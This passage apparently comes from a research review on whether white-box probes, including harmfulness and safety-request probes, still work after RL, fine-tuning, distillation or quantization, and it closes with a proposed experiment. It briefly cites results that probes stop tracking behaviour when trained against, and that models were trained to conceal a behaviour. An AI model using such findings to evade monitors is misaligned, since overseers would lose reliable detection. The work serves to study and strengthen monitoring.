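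A two-coordinate example shows how this can happen. Suppose the class means in the base model differ by 1 along the first coordinate, and the probe reads only that coordinate. Training then adds a difference of 0.6 along the second coordinate, which turns the direction between the means by 31°. The old probe's scores don't change at all, so its AUC stays the same. What changes is how well a new probe could do, and that depends on the spread along the second coordinate:

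| Spread along first coordinate | Spread along second | Old probe's separation | Best new probe's separation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.17 | 86% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.04 | 96% |

The first row matches the cosine of 31°. In the second row, the old probe keeps more than the cosine would give, because prompts vary so much along the new coordinate for unrelated reasons that a new probe gains little by using it.

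Tsatsos suggests a related explanation, that part of the rotation is perpendicular to the probe's w, so the probe can't detect it. The evidence for the pattern is slight, because it comes from four distilled models, and in the instruction-tuned ones the share kept ranged from 7 points below the cosine to 8 points above it.

### Checkpoints after reinforcement learning

In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tested four checkpoints from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that trained the same base models with reinforcement learning alone. The checkpoints' activations had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base models' activations, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The safety direction turned by less than 3°, and the AUC changed by at most 0.002.

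Tsatsos draws no conclusion about reinforcement learning from this, because a model that has barely changed can't test whether a probe still works after a change. That reasoning is right for larger changes, but the lack of change is encouraging for someone deciding whether to keep a harmfulness probe after a similar run. The result comes from a single author, with incomplete records. SimpleRL-Zoo has three releases for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Tsatsos did not record which one the run used.

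*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) reports a worse result from a longer run, in which Olmo-3-7B was trained for 2,400 steps of GRPO on code. Each prompt lists several entities, each with a one-word task, then adds distracting text and asks for one entity's task. The probe predicts the correct task from the activation at the final token.

The base-model probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4% over the run, while the accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%. Refitting therefore recovered about half of the 15-point loss, the half that came from a mismatch between the old probe and the new activations.

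This is the clearest reported failure of a base-model probe after reinforcement learning, but the size of the drop is hard to compare with Tsatsos's results because accuracy can fall when AUC does not. The probe chooses among 25 tasks, so a constant shift in one task's score can change which task scores highest without changing that task's AUC.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also report a significant decline for the refitted probe in one section and no detected trend in another. The p-value they give for the frozen probe's steady decline, 0.0004, requires seven checkpoints, but they describe only five from this run. They have not released the underlying data with the paper. The experiment is a poor basis for estimating how much accuracy probes lose over long runs, though it is a good reason to recheck them afterward.

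Ravulapalli and Chadha also measured probe accuracy on the same kind of task in OLMo-2-7B after each stage of its post-training. Accuracy rose from 78.7% to 95.3% with SFT, then stayed roughly level through DPO and RLVR.

During the code run, steering the model by adding a probe-derived direction to its activations recovered part of the accuracy that the model itself had lost. The direction could therefore still influence the output, although this doesn't show that the model normally uses it.

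Sparse autoencoder results suggest that a probe on an early layer would face less change than one near the output. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* tracks Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 13 GRPO checkpoints. The largest change in any feature's mean activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. About 86% of the total increase in the amplified features came in the first 50 steps. However, the researchers trained their autoencoder on activations from the base model and all the later checkpoints together, and one trained on the base model alone might fit the later checkpoints less well.

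*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) fitted separate probes to a base model and its reinforcement-learning successor and compared their directions. This can show whether the two models represent a concept similarly, but it doesn't test whether the base model's probe works on the trained model. Tsatsos's results show that these two questions can have different answers.

### Failures after other kinds of training

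Duan found many more failures than Tsatsos did. Duan's benchmark contains 2,520 test cases, each combining a model, a probe, an update, a layer and a random sample of the probe's training data. After fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases and ended below 0.70 in almost 14%. With adapters trained on a quantized model, it fell by at least 0.05 in 54% of cases. Quantization alone caused a drop that large in only 1.9% of cases.

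The concept mattered almost as much as the update:

| Probe | Median AUC before update | Cases losing at least 0.05 AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | 57% |
| Harmfulness | 0.95 | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21% |
| Safe or unsafe request (XSTest) | 0.99 | 8% |

The most stable probe was based on XSTest, the prompt set Tsatsos used. Tsatsos's results may therefore be more favourable than they would have been for other concepts. However, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports that frozen XSTest probes lost accuracy after a small amount of fine-tuning on refusals.

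Surprisingly, light adapter training broke many probes, while distillation on 800,000 samples broke none. Tsatsos chose the layer at which the training prompts were easiest to separate and averaged activations over eight tokens. Duan tested six fixed layers, some early in the network, and used only the final token. Some of Duan's adapters also trained the model on the subject a probe monitored, such as removing personal information from text. Any of these differences could explain the different results, but neither study isolates their effects.

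When a probe fails on an updated model, the information it detected is usually still there. Probes that Duan refitted on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also repaired the original probes without labels, by running both models on the same prompts, fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the original probe to the result. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair in a separate set of 216. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a more extreme example, in which frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training, and a map fitted on unlabelled pairs restored them in all nine cases. Neither study used reinforcement learning.

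In other cases it is unclear whether the probe failed or the model's beliefs changed. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that describe invented facts. They fitted belief probes on factual statements in the unmodified model, then used them to separate real entities from fictional ones. On Qwen3-14B, the average AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 after direct fine-tuning, but only to 0.75 when they trained an adapter on the pretrained model and then added it to the post-trained one. On Llama-3.3-70B, neither method lowered the average AUC by more than 0.02.

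But this training is meant to change beliefs. It made the models treat some fictional companies and characters as real, so even a probe that tracked belief perfectly should have become worse at separating fact from fiction. More training doesn't always make an old probe worse. A further round, which taught the models to conceal a behaviour, raised the Qwen averages again, to 0.75 and 0.83.

Tsatsos, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) found in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* that probes trained on base models often transfer to their instruction-tuned versions. Tsatsos also describes work by Kissane and colleagues, who applied base-model sparse autoencoders to chat models. On Mistral-7B, the base-model autoencoder preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for an autoencoder trained on the chat model. On Gemma v1 2B, however,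 the base-model autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

All these tests apply to models whose training did not use the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a frozen probe can stop tracking the behaviour it was meant to detect when its score is used as the training signal.

### Which measurements could predict a failure

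Six measurements could plausibly predict whether a base-model probe still works. The first four require only the two sets of weights, while the other two require running both models on the same prompts.

| Measurement | Needs both models' activations | Takes account of the probe | Direct comparison with probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update sparsity | No | No | None known |
| Spectral drift | No | No | None known |
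| Rotation of the top subspaces | No | No | None known |
| Update norm | No | No | Small models only |
| Activation similarity | Yes | No | Tsatsos, in a few models |
| Change in the probe's score | Yes | Yes | None known |

Duan's quantized models help test whether the weight measurements predict probe failure. Only 1.5% of cases in the 8-bit and 4-bit group lost 0.05 AUC or more, even though the sparsity, update norm and spectral drift of the 4-bit models would all suggest a serious risk to probes. Rounding a model to 4 bits changes nearly every weight, so the update's sparsity is close to zero. If the weights are Gaussian, the update is about 10% as large as the matrix, over 20 times the relative size of the update in the 3,000-step RLVR run. If the rounding errors also behave like isotropic noise, they shift the spectrum by roughly 0.5% of the matrix's norm, or 50 times as far as that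 run did.

The likely reason is that rounding noise spreads over thousands of directions, while a probe measures only one. A rank-16 LoRA adapter concentrates its update in at most 16 directions per matrix, which training selects for their effect on the output. Update norm is therefore a poor way to compare training with rounding, though it may still work well for comparing similar kinds of training, as the small SFT models of Luo and colleagues suggest.

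Spectral drift could also miss failures. Ravulapalli and Chadha didn't examine the weights of their code model, but if that run resembled the RLVR runs in *ISO*, its singular values hardly changed while the frozen probe lost 15 points of accuracy. Computing the drift from the public checkpoints would show whether this happened.

Rotation of the top subspaces has slightly better support, because *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* links it to hidden-state drift, but the further link to probe accuracy is still an inference. Tsatsos's rotation results don't establish that link, because they concern a direction between activations, not the singular directions of a weight matrix.

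Activation similarity is informative mainly when it is very high. The SimpleRL-Zoo checkpoints had almost identical activations and almost identical AUCs. The distilled models had much lower similarities but also kept their AUCs, so low similarity didn't mean the probes had failed. Even a similarity of 0.9998 doesn't guarantee that a probe still works, because it allows an activation of length 100 to move by 2. If the class means are only 4 apart, a move of that size along w covers half the gap.

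*PEFT-Arena* (2026) combines weights and activations by multiplying the weight update by activations saved from the original model. This measures how strongly the update affects inputs the model receives. Across 68 SFT checkpoints, disturbing the directions that general test questions activate was associated with losing general abilities. The published correlations come from one matrix in layer 18 and don't involve probes. Multiplying the result by the probe's vector w would adapt the method to a particular probe, but it would still miss changes inherited from earlier layers.

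The change in the probe's own score includes those inherited changes and excludes movement that the probe can't detect. Measuring it requires only unlabelled prompts. These properties make it the most promising of the six in theory, though no one seems to have tested how well it predicts AUC loss. Its variation from prompt to prompt matters more for that prediction than its average. If labelled prompts are available, measuring the AUC directly is simpler.

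Duan predicted probes' AUC losses without using the updated weights, relying on features such as the distance between the class means and the probe's performance on the original model. For kinds of update that the predictor had not seen, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average over similar cases. Any weight measurement should have to predict AUC losses better than this.

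No published study appears to report both spectral drift and the accuracy of a base-model probe for the same checkpoints. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) may come closest. It studies the low-rank structure of the changes that reinforcement learning makes to robot-control models, and tests probes on the policies before and after training. However, a low-rank change can either preserve or alter the spectrum, so the study does not provide the comparison needed here.

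### An experiment that could decide

The comparison should use many copies of one base model. Some would be trained with RLVR, using several learning rates and random seeds, and a few of these runs should last at least 3,000 updates. Others would be trained with SFT, either on a stronger model's outputs or on the base model's own correct answers. Using both sources would help separate the effect of the SFT loss from the effect of unfamiliar text.

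The researchers would save a checkpoint each time the update reached a set size, such as 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of the weights' norm. Long RLVR runs can reach 0.4%, while distillation would probably pass it early. The researchers should keep the weights in float32 so that rounding doesn't distort the smallest updates. They should also measure the update only over the matrices before the probe's layer, since later ones can't affect the probe's input.

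At every checkpoint, researchers would test probes for several concepts, including some that Duan found fragile, such as personal information. Each test needs to report the old probe's AUC, a refitted probe's AUC, and the false-alarm rate at the old threshold. The refitted probe shows whether the information is still there.

The probes should run on fixed prompts and on the models' own responses. In 12 cases, Duan found that AUC fell by an average of 0.08 on responses and 0.03 on prompts, so testing prompts alone could miss much of the decline. The two-part comparison described earlier would then separate the effect of the weights from that of the text.

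The main analysis would ask whether spectral drift improves a prediction that already uses update size. The normalized spectral shift equals ρ multiplied by the relative size of the update, so once the size is known, the drift adds only ρ. One could fit

loss of separation = a + b·log(relative update size) + c·log ρ

with a separate baseline for each concept. Separation is a better outcome than AUC here, because AUC hardly moves when it is close to 1. The test is whether including ρ improves predictions for whole training runs that the fit didn't use. Splitting individual checkpoints at random would make the task too easy, because neighbouring checkpoints from one run are nearly the same model.

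The analysis also has to work within RLVR and within SFT separately. In *ISO*, ρ was much higher after SFT than after RLVR, so if checkpoints from both methods are analyzed together, ρ could indicate little more than which method produced each one.

An intervention would give stronger evidence than a correlation. The researchers could take an SFT checkpoint on which a probe has failed and restore the base model's singular values while keeping the trained directions. With a ρ of 32%, as in the SFT stage of the 1.5B model, this would move the weights about a third as far as training did. As a control, they could shrink the whole update until the weights had moved back by the same distance. If restoring the singular values helped the probe more than shrinking the update did, the change in singular values would be part of the reason the probe failed.

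Finally, some probes need to fail, because if every probe kept its AUC, as in Tsatsos's eight comparisons, we couldn't tell a good predictor from a useless one. The SFT runs should therefore continue past the matched sizes until some probes stop working. The experiment should also test the probes on randomly perturbed copies of the base model to show how large an update can be without harming them.
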